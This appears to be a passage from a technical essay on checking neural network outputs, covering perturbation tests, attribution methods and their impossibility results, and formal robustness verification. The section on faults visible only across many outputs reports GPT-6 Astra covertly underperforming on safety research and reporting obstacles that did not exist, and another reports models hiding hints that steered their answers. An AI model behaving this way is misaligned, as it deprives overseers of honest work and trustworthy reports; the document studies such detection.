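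The steps of an argument depend on each other, as the components of a network do, but this dependence is easier to handle because a checker can assume a step's premises and judge only whether its conclusion follows. If a premise later turns out to be false, everything built on it loses its support. This is how one sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. The checker's errors also accumulate. If a checker judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of judging every step of a 100-step argument correctly.

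Breaking an argument into very small steps makes it easier to locate an error. But in ordinary prose, writers rarely list their premises, and a checker that has to guess them may guess wrong. Fang and colleagues therefore check loosely written arguments one paragraph at a time, giving the checker all the earlier paragraphs that have passed. They report that this works better than checking the whole argument at once, which tends to miss small flaws.

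### Changing the question

When there is no proof to check or code to run, a tester can change the input and see whether the output responds as it should. The simplest version is to change one fact that ought to matter. Suppose a model recommends a dose of a drug that doctors prescribe in proportion to body weight. Halving the patient's weight in the question should halve the dose. If the dose stays the same, that counts against the original recommendation, because it suggests that the weight did not affect it.

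In the XOR network, the input (1, 1) gives 0. Changing x₁ to 0 raises the output to 1, as it should. But changing both inputs to 0 leaves the output at 0, and a tester who tried only this might conclude that the network ignored its inputs. Redundant facts can also mislead a tester, because if two symptoms each justify a diagnosis, removing either one should leave the diagnosis unchanged. So interdependence complicates these tests too, but here it is between the facts in the input. A medical case may contain a dozen relevant facts, few enough to test in combination.

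A matched pair is two inputs that are identical except for one thing that ought to be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name on a job application. It tests whether the output depends on that thing. If the recommendation changes with the name, that counts against it. Swapping the side markers on chest X-rays, as in the study of COVID-19 detectors, was the same kind of test. If the recommendation stays the same, the tester has ruled out only the influence of that one change. Ruling out the influence of every small change at once requires a formal proof.

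Asking a question again in different words can expose an error even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Can 91 be divided by a whole number other than 1 and itself?" require opposite answers. If a model answers yes to both, the tester knows one answer is wrong without having to work out that 91 is 7 × 13. But consistent answers may both be wrong, and a careless rewording can change the question.

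### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same question can receive different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took a wide spread of meanings as a sign that the model was making things up. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, this measure had an AUC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that ignored meaning.

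If the answers scatter, that is evidence against any one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence for an answer, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If a model picks the right one of two possible answers with probability 0.6, the majority of 11 samples will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority will be right only about 25 per cent of the time, and taking more samples lowers that figure further. The two answers in a matched pair may also differ by chance, so the tester has to sample both versions repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears.

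Asking the model how confident it is would take less work, but its answer can be less reliable than guessing. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested this on four model families and found AUCs between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. The models gave the highest confidence ratings to plausible inventions, such as details of a nonexistent syndrome. In principle, a tester could treat high confidence as a sign of error, but that would be safe only if new questions resembled the ones in the experiment.

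They had more success with the entropy of the probabilities for the next token,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. This gave an AUC of 0.757. It failed for citations, because the models produced invented references with more certainty than real ones.

Mason and Anand also prove that a supervisor who sees only a model's text cannot reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications. Their example is a question about what a certain Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. The same fluent answer could accurately report the study or describe one that never existed. But the proof assumes that the supervisor lacks the resources to check the claim, so it doesn't apply to anyone with the time to look for the study.

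### Hints that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers use a matched pair of prompts to test whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. If it doesn't, that counts against the reasoning as an explanation of the answer, though the answer may still be right.

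In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints to prompts, such as a user's remark in favour of a wrong option or a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, yet the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. They used six types of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor preferred a certain option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

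A model could follow most of those hints without any written working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the hints more complicated, so that the models had to work something out to use them. The models then nearly always wrote out how they had used the hint. Written reasoning seems to be a better guide when the model needs it to reach the answer, but it is hard to judge from the text alone whether the model needed it.

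### Faults that only many outputs reveal

Some faults in a network are visible only across many outputs. Similarly, one dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain, but dry weather after most such forecasts would. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a fault of this kind in GPT-6 Astra. The company's researchers had noticed that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions, or reported obstacles that did not exist, when they used it for AI safety research.

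To test this, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two versions in each pair used technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting the work either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capability framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

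The model missed most of the items under either framing, so a poor result on one safety task could easily come from an honest attempt. A tester would need about 490 independent items under each framing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The tester would need more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In the paired tasks, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals. Excluding attempts in which the reasoning stated an intention to secretly withhold help reduced it only to 4.7 points. When OpenAI also excluded every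 attempt whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Ethical doubt in the reasoning was therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that the model held back in a particular attempt.

Someone with only one session to examine can still check particular claims in it, such as whether a reported obstacle exists. They can also give the task to another model. IT之家 reports that an OpenAI researcher using Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for several days, then advanced quickly after switching to a different model. This difference was a good reason to suspect Astra's work, but by itself it could not show whether Astra had held back or was worse at the task.

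## Attributing an output to parts of the input

Changing the input by hand shows only what those particular changes do. Input attribution aims to give a more compact account by scoring each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a medical record. In a linear model, the output is a sum with one term for each part, and those terms are the scores. The output of a large network has no such obvious division, and different methods can give very different scores for the same output.

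### Gradient scores

Let F(x) be the network's output on the input x. The simplest score for the i-th part of the input is the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that part changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the parts. Some researchers multiply each gradient by xᵢ, which gives wᵢxᵢ in a linear model with weights wᵢ.

In the XOR network, both gradients at (1, 1) are −1. They correctly predict the effect of lowering either input to 0, but not the effect of lowering both.

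The gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients, Shapley values and the baseline

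Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of anything informative. For photographs they use a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages each gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that part of the input has moved:

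IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example with the flat section, a baseline of 0 gives an average gradient of ½ over a distance of 2, so the score is 1. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Start with every part of the input absent, add the parts one at a time, and record how much the output changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are present, then

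φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i.

Most networks cannot run with part of the input missing, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. One can set the absent parts to their baseline values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead define v(S) as the expected output given only the parts in S. The network's average output is then the baseline. They call this version SHAP. An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

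Both methods have two properties that seem natural for a division into shares. Completeness means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) or, for SHAP, to the difference between the output and the average output. Linearity means that if F = a·G + b·H, each input part's score for F is a times its score for G plus b times its score for H.

Each method also has a proof of uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that are complete, give absent inputs zero, and are consistent. Consistency means that an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients are the only scores based on a single path that always treat interchangeable inputs alike.

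Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. An example is F = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". As with the conjunction in the second section, no fact about the function determines the shares.

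The scores can still be useful. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. This led them to find a flaw in the network's design that made it treat those atoms alike. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores showed that the name "charles" pushed a question towards "yes or no".

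### Two zeros for inputs that matter

The XOR network shows how such scores can be misleading. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the straight line between them consists of the points (α, α), with α running from 0 to 1. Up to α = ½, only h₁ is active, and the gradient with respect to each input is +1. After that, h₂ is active too, and both gradients are −1. Each gradient therefore averages 0 along the line, so both inputs get a score of 0.

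Shapley values give the same result. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its average contribution is 0. The calculation for x₂ is identical.

Completeness holds because the two attributions of 0 sum to the difference between the two outputs, which are both 0. But changing either input alone from 1 to 0 changes the output to 1. Each zero is a correct average of two opposite effects that cancel out, so it doesn't show either effect.

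The scores also depend heavily on the baseline:

| Method | Baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | Average over the four cases | −¼ | −¼ |

With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 because it has the same value in the baseline as in the input. For the same reason, a black pixel always scores 0 against a black image, even if the network relies on its being black. The scores in each row are correct for that row's baseline, so a score means very little unless its baseline is given.

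### Scores for interactions

What the zeros leave out is the interaction between the inputs:

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

Each input adds 1 by itself, and having both subtracts 2 from their sum, so the output is 0. Shapley values split the −2 equally, so each input gets 1 − 1 = 0. Reporting 1, 1 and −2 separately makes it easy to see why the output is 0. *TT-FSI* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute interaction scores, notes that a single number per input cannot represent joint effects.

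*InstaSHAP* (2025) compares several ways to extend Shapley values to groups of inputs. The index that Grabisch and Roubens proposed in 1999 does not satisfy completeness. For the XOR network, it gives each input 0 and the pair −2, which do not add up to the change in output. Two later methods, the Shapley–Taylor index and n-Shapley values, restore completeness by giving each input 1 and the pair −2.

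As with ablations, the difficulty is the number of combinations. A prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups of all sizes. Even a list of all the pairs would be too long for most readers, and it might omit an interaction among three words.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids testing every group by estimating the effects of all 2ⁿ ways of masking an input's n parts from a sample of them. In one test, people had labelled the sentences, at most three, that had to be combined to answer a question about a longer text. In one example, SPEX identified the three labelled sentences as the most important three-way interaction. On long inputs, masking the parts SPEX selected changed the output more than masking those selected by methods that score each part separately. A short list of interactions can therefore explain some outputs well, but a given output may not have such a list.

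### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any method that is complete and linear, a score near zero is not safe evidence that an input makes no difference. People often read scores this way. The paper gives the example of a study of clinical trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on its measure of patient survival. The proof requires linearity only in the narrow sense that, if the network is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score must depend only on the function of that input.

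The theorem has three further conditions:

- The input in question can take a continuous range of values around its actual one.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs that can take many discrete values, but it does not cover an input that can take only two, such as a word that is either present or masked.

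Suppose a user wants to use an input's score to decide whether raising that input would raise or lower the output. Any rule for deciding has one success rate for networks where the output rises and another for networks where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each rate on the network where the rule does worst, and prove that the two rates cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with ½ for each, so in the worst case a rule based on the scores is no better than random guessing. Because the result concerns only the worst case, it does not imply that half of the answers about real networks are wrong.

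Two functions of a single input show the idea behind the proof. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1, and the neighbourhood the range from 0.9 to 1.1. The first function is F(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then equals 2 − x throughout the neighbourhood. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires both scores to be 1. But a small increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second.

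We can give the function any score by changing it outside the neighbourhood, whatever it does inside. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to networks with many inputs by using functions that depend on only one input. Linearity then reduces the problem to the single-input case.

Worst cases might be rare, so they also studied averages. They considered the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of these functions. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and compared the scores with the effect of varying one input over a small range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image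 tests used scores for individual pixels, so a method might still be able to identify a larger region, such as the metal marker on a chest X-ray.

The theorem limits someone who knows only the scores, but a person checking an output can usually run the network as well. In the one-input example, gradients of +1 and −1 distinguish the two functions immediately, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always reveal whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. For larger changes, they propose trying many nearby inputs. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. To find out whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by ε or more, the user tries n random values within that range. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

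1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a 92 per cent chance of detection. If L is 100, the same chance requires over 600 tries. The number of tries also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels and L = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 are needed. The question can therefore still be answered when inputs are interdependent, but it takes many more tries.

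In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be computing. Gradients are not informative if that set includes every differentiable function, because the slope at one point does not determine how far that slope continues. SHAP is not informative for the set of all decision trees. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. Someone who relies on an explanation alone therefore needs a reason to think the network behaves simply near the input.

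### Rankings that change with retraining

A more recent impossibility result concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model, usually measured by average absolute SHAP value over many examples. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three requirements. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the input with the higher score first. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced. It is complete, in a sense unrelated to the scores adding up, if it ranks every pair of inputs without ties.

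When inputs are correlated, equally good models often disagree about which matters more. In lending data, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio are often correlated, and one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income while another produces one that relies mainly on the ratio. This disagreement is enough to prove that no ranking of the inputs can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, say income above the ratio. To be stable, it must keep that order for every model, but to be faithful, it must reverse the order for models that rely more on the ratio. Starting with the ratio above income leads to the same contradiction.

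Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, taking the disagreement between models as an assumption. They also argue that disagreement is inevitable when the data and the training procedure treat two correlated inputs symmetrically, though one step of that argument is informal. Disagreement seems to be common in practice, since they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

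The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages the scores. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, two rankings based on single models disagreed about a pair of correlated inputs 18.7 per cent of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3.7 per cent. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the rate was still 29.8 per cent with 25 models, and reached zero only with 50. Training this many models would take an enormous amount of computation for a large language model. The resulting ranking is also incomplete, since inputs with equal average importance are tied.

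The average also describes a family of models, so it may be wrong about the one in use. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and one network uses only the first while another uses only the second. Averaging the two networks' attributions gives each thermometer half the credit, which is wrong for both networks. Someone checking an output of the first network can change one reading at a time and find that only the first thermometer matters. They do not need stability across models, because they are asking about only one. The same proof would apply to the scores for a single output if equally good models ranked the inputs differently, but there would still be a faithful ranking for the model that produced the output.

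### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recomputing the heatmaps. A heatmap that stays the same when all the learned weights are gone cannot explain what the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

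Gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost at once. A person judging by eye could have missed this, because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which kept the outline of a bird visible.

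These verdicts depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted that object in trained models and gave visibly different heatmaps for random models. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, a method can pass both original tests and still be useless for a particular task.

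The problem also affects explanations other than heatmaps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that many kinds of explanation can look plausible for networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each explanation statistically against alternatives. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with automatic ratings of the features inside language models.

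### Removing the inputs with the highest scores

Another test is to remove the parts of the input with the highest scores and see whether the output changes more than it does when other parts are removed. But a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scoring pixels from the images, trains new networks on what is left, and measures how far their accuracy falls.

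Retraining solves one problem but introduces another, because it tests a different network from the one the scores were computed for. If two inputs carry the same information, the new network can learn to use whichever remains, so accuracy may not fall until both are removed. ROAR is therefore better suited to comparing methods over a whole dataset than to checking the scores for one output.

Retraining a large language model for each test would take far too much computation, so recent tests remove or weaken tokens in the prompt. *Noiser* (2025) compares ten methods on models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. On one dataset with Llama3-8B, integrated gradients scored 3.72 for faithfulness and SHAP scored 0.77. On another dataset with the same model, integrated gradients scored 0.69 and SHAP scored 1.41. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will score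 well on another.

Prompts with missing tokens can also be unlike anything the model was trained on. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) weakens tokens instead of deleting them, and adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. Without this adjustment, a method could appear better only because its scores disturbed the prompt more.

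*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for language models because a model may ignore the text in the prompt and answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt contains a passage stating that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital. Deleting the passage will probably leave the answer unchanged. This shows that the model did not need the passage, but it may still have used the passage when it was there. The passage and the model's memory are redundant, so removing only one of them can fail to reveal its contribution, as can ablating one of two redundant components.

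### Answers that build on earlier tokens

For a language model, all these methods explain one token at a time. To explain a longer answer, researchers have often scored the parts of the prompt separately for each generated token and added up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this leaves out any influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a model first writes an intermediate result that depends entirely on one number in the prompt, and its final token depends 80 per cent on that result and 20 per cent on a second number. The direct scores for the final token are 0 for the first number and 0.2 for the second. Tracing the influence back through the intermediate result gives 0.8 and 0.2.

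Walker and Ewetz do this for every token. They collect the direct influences in a matrix A, in which each row contains the influences on one token, and compute

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each power of A covers paths with one more step. The sum is finite because a token can influence only later ones. This improved the measured faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40 per cent on average.

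The calculation treats influence as if it added up linearly, which Walker and Ewetz accept as a simplification. They also set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1, because positive and negative influences could otherwise cancel along the paths. This avoids the misleading zeros of the XOR network but hides evidence against the answer. If a symptom in a prompt made a diagnosis less likely and the model gave that diagnosis anyway, the symptom's direct influence on it would count as zero.

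## Guaranteeing that an output survives small changes

Testing a thousand nearby inputs can show that an output is fragile, but it cannot rule out fragility, because untested inputs remain. A formal guarantee covers every nearby input. Local robustness is the property that the output stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance of the given one, and a verifier is a program that tries to prove this property.

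### What the guarantee covers

The person asking for the guarantee chooses an input x, a distance ε, and a property P that the output must keep. The network F is locally robust at x if

P(F(x′)) holds for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance is usually either the largest change in any single part of the input, which makes the region a box, or the Euclidean distance, which makes it a ball. For a classifier that assigns x to class c, the property is usually that c keeps the highest score. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the same condition negatively, requiring that no input in the region lead to an output in a set marked as unsafe.

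A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or neither within the time allowed. Returning neither is not evidence that the output is fragile, since the verifier's method may be too crude to find a proof.

A robust output can still be wrong, and the usefulness of a proof also depends on ε. With ε = 1, the box around (1, 1) contains (0, 1), which should receive a different answer, so a network that gives the same answer throughout the box must be wrong on at least one of these two points.

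### Bounding the XOR network

The inputs to the XOR network start at (1, 1), and each can move by up to 0.1. Any output y below 0.5 counts as a 0, so we need to prove that y stays below 0.5 throughout this region.

The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number in the calculation with a range:

1. Each input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. So h₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2.
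3. Since y = h₁ − 2·h₂, it lies between 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6 and 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6.

The upper bound is above 0.5, so the proof fails even though the claim is true. Reaching 0.6 would require h₁ to be 2.2 while h₂ was 0.8. No input produces that combination, because both neurons depend on the same sum and h₁ exceeds h₂ by exactly 1 everywhere in the region, a relationship that interval bounds lose.

Linear bounds keep it by writing each quantity as a formula in the original changes. Let x₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Both neurons are active throughout the region, so

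h₁ = 2 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂
h₂ = 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂
y = h₁ − 2·h₂ = −0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

The output therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which proves the claim. Many verifiers store such formulas as a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a sequence of linear expressions with shared generators. The generators here are e₁ and e₂.

If each input can move by up to δ, interval bounds give an upper limit of 6δ for y, while the true maximum is 2δ as long as h₂ stays active. Interval bounds can therefore prove the claim only for δ below about 0.083, whereas linear bounds can prove it up to the true limit of 0.25.

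In this example, the interdependence of the two neurons makes the tight proof possible. The loose bound came from treating them as independent. However, a verifier must carry the shared terms through the network, and their number grows with every approximation it makes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that limiting the number of generators saves computation but reduces precision.

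### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. In the example, this lets even interval bounds prove the claim. The verifier first splits the region at x₁ = 1. In the half where x₁ is larger, y is at most 0.4. In the other half the upper bound is exactly 0.5, not below 0.5 as the claim requires, so the verifier splits that half at x₂ = 1. The two quarters have upper bounds of 0.4 and 0.3. The claim therefore holds in all three boxes, which together cover the region.

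Splitting inputs works well for a network with two inputs. But a network that takes a small colour photograph has 3,072, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For such networks, verifiers usually split on the state of a neuron instead.

Suppose each input of the XOR network can move by 0.6, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ now runs from 0.8 to 3.2, so h₂ may be active or inactive, and no single linear formula describes it. A verifier can replace h₂ with a straight line that never rises above it, such as x₁ + x₂ − 1. This gives y ≤ 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which can be as large as 1.2, so the bound is too loose to prove the claim. Checking the two cases for h₂ separately does prove it. If h₂ is active, the sum is at least 1, so y = 2 − (x₁ + x₂) is at most 1. If h₂ is inactive, y equals the sum, which is at most 1.

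A line with half the slope, ½(x₁ + x₂ − 1), would have avoided the split. Like the earlier line, it never rises above h₂, and it gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. Its α part adjusts the slopes of such lines to get the tightest bound, and its β part uses the conditions from each split, such as "h₂ is inactive", when computing the bounds. If k neurons could be either active or inactive, there may be 2ᵏ cases to consider. Good bounds often settle many cases at once, but exact verification is NP-hard, so some problems are likely to remain too hard to solve.

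### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. All the tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

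*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, and thirteen competed in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (93.8 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and all 245 problems in the second track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds without splitting, produced only 544 proofs in the main track.

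The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems, so it is not the chance that a verifier can settle a question about an arbitrary network. Nearly a third of the main track, 1,080 problems, concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without them the winner's rate falls to 91 per cent. On the other hand, the people who proposed some image problems had removed those that a basic verifier could solve.

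| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

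VGGNet-16 was the largest network. Its 18 problems ranged from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and the winner proved every one. The vision transformers had less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and only two or three layers, yet the same tool settled 61.5 per cent of their problems. Another benchmark used networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, including transformers that generate images, but only five inputs could vary.

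Difficulty thus depends on the network's size, the region, the type of arithmetic and the number of neurons that can switch on or off within the region. For example, the ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network to have more of these neurons while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Current language models are still far larger than any network in the competition. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer.

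Verifiers can also make mistakes. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner did, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track. The people who proposed the vision-transformer problems had removed any for which they found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose unsound tools. Another benchmark contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error and came second overall. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs.

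### Rounding errors

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Judges in earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly, which could make a true claim look false.

For example, if each input to the XOR network moves by at most 0.2499 from (1, 1), the output y is at most 0.4998, so it stays below 0.5. If a judge allowed each input to move an extra 0.0001, the point (0.75, 0.75) would count as a counterexample, because its output is exactly 0.5. One tool could then have a correct proof while another had an accepted counterexample to the same claim.

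In 2026 the judges required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. They checked each one by running the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the judges did not use its counterexample to penalise other tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so a case very close to the boundary could give a different result on another machine.

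### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing offers a statistical guarantee for networks that are too large for these proofs. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. Given an input x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with different random noise added to every part, and returns the most common class. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the main result, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If one class is sufficiently more likely than the others under the noise, g gives that class throughout a ball around x. When the leading class has a probability of at least p, with p above ½, the radius of the ball is

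R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

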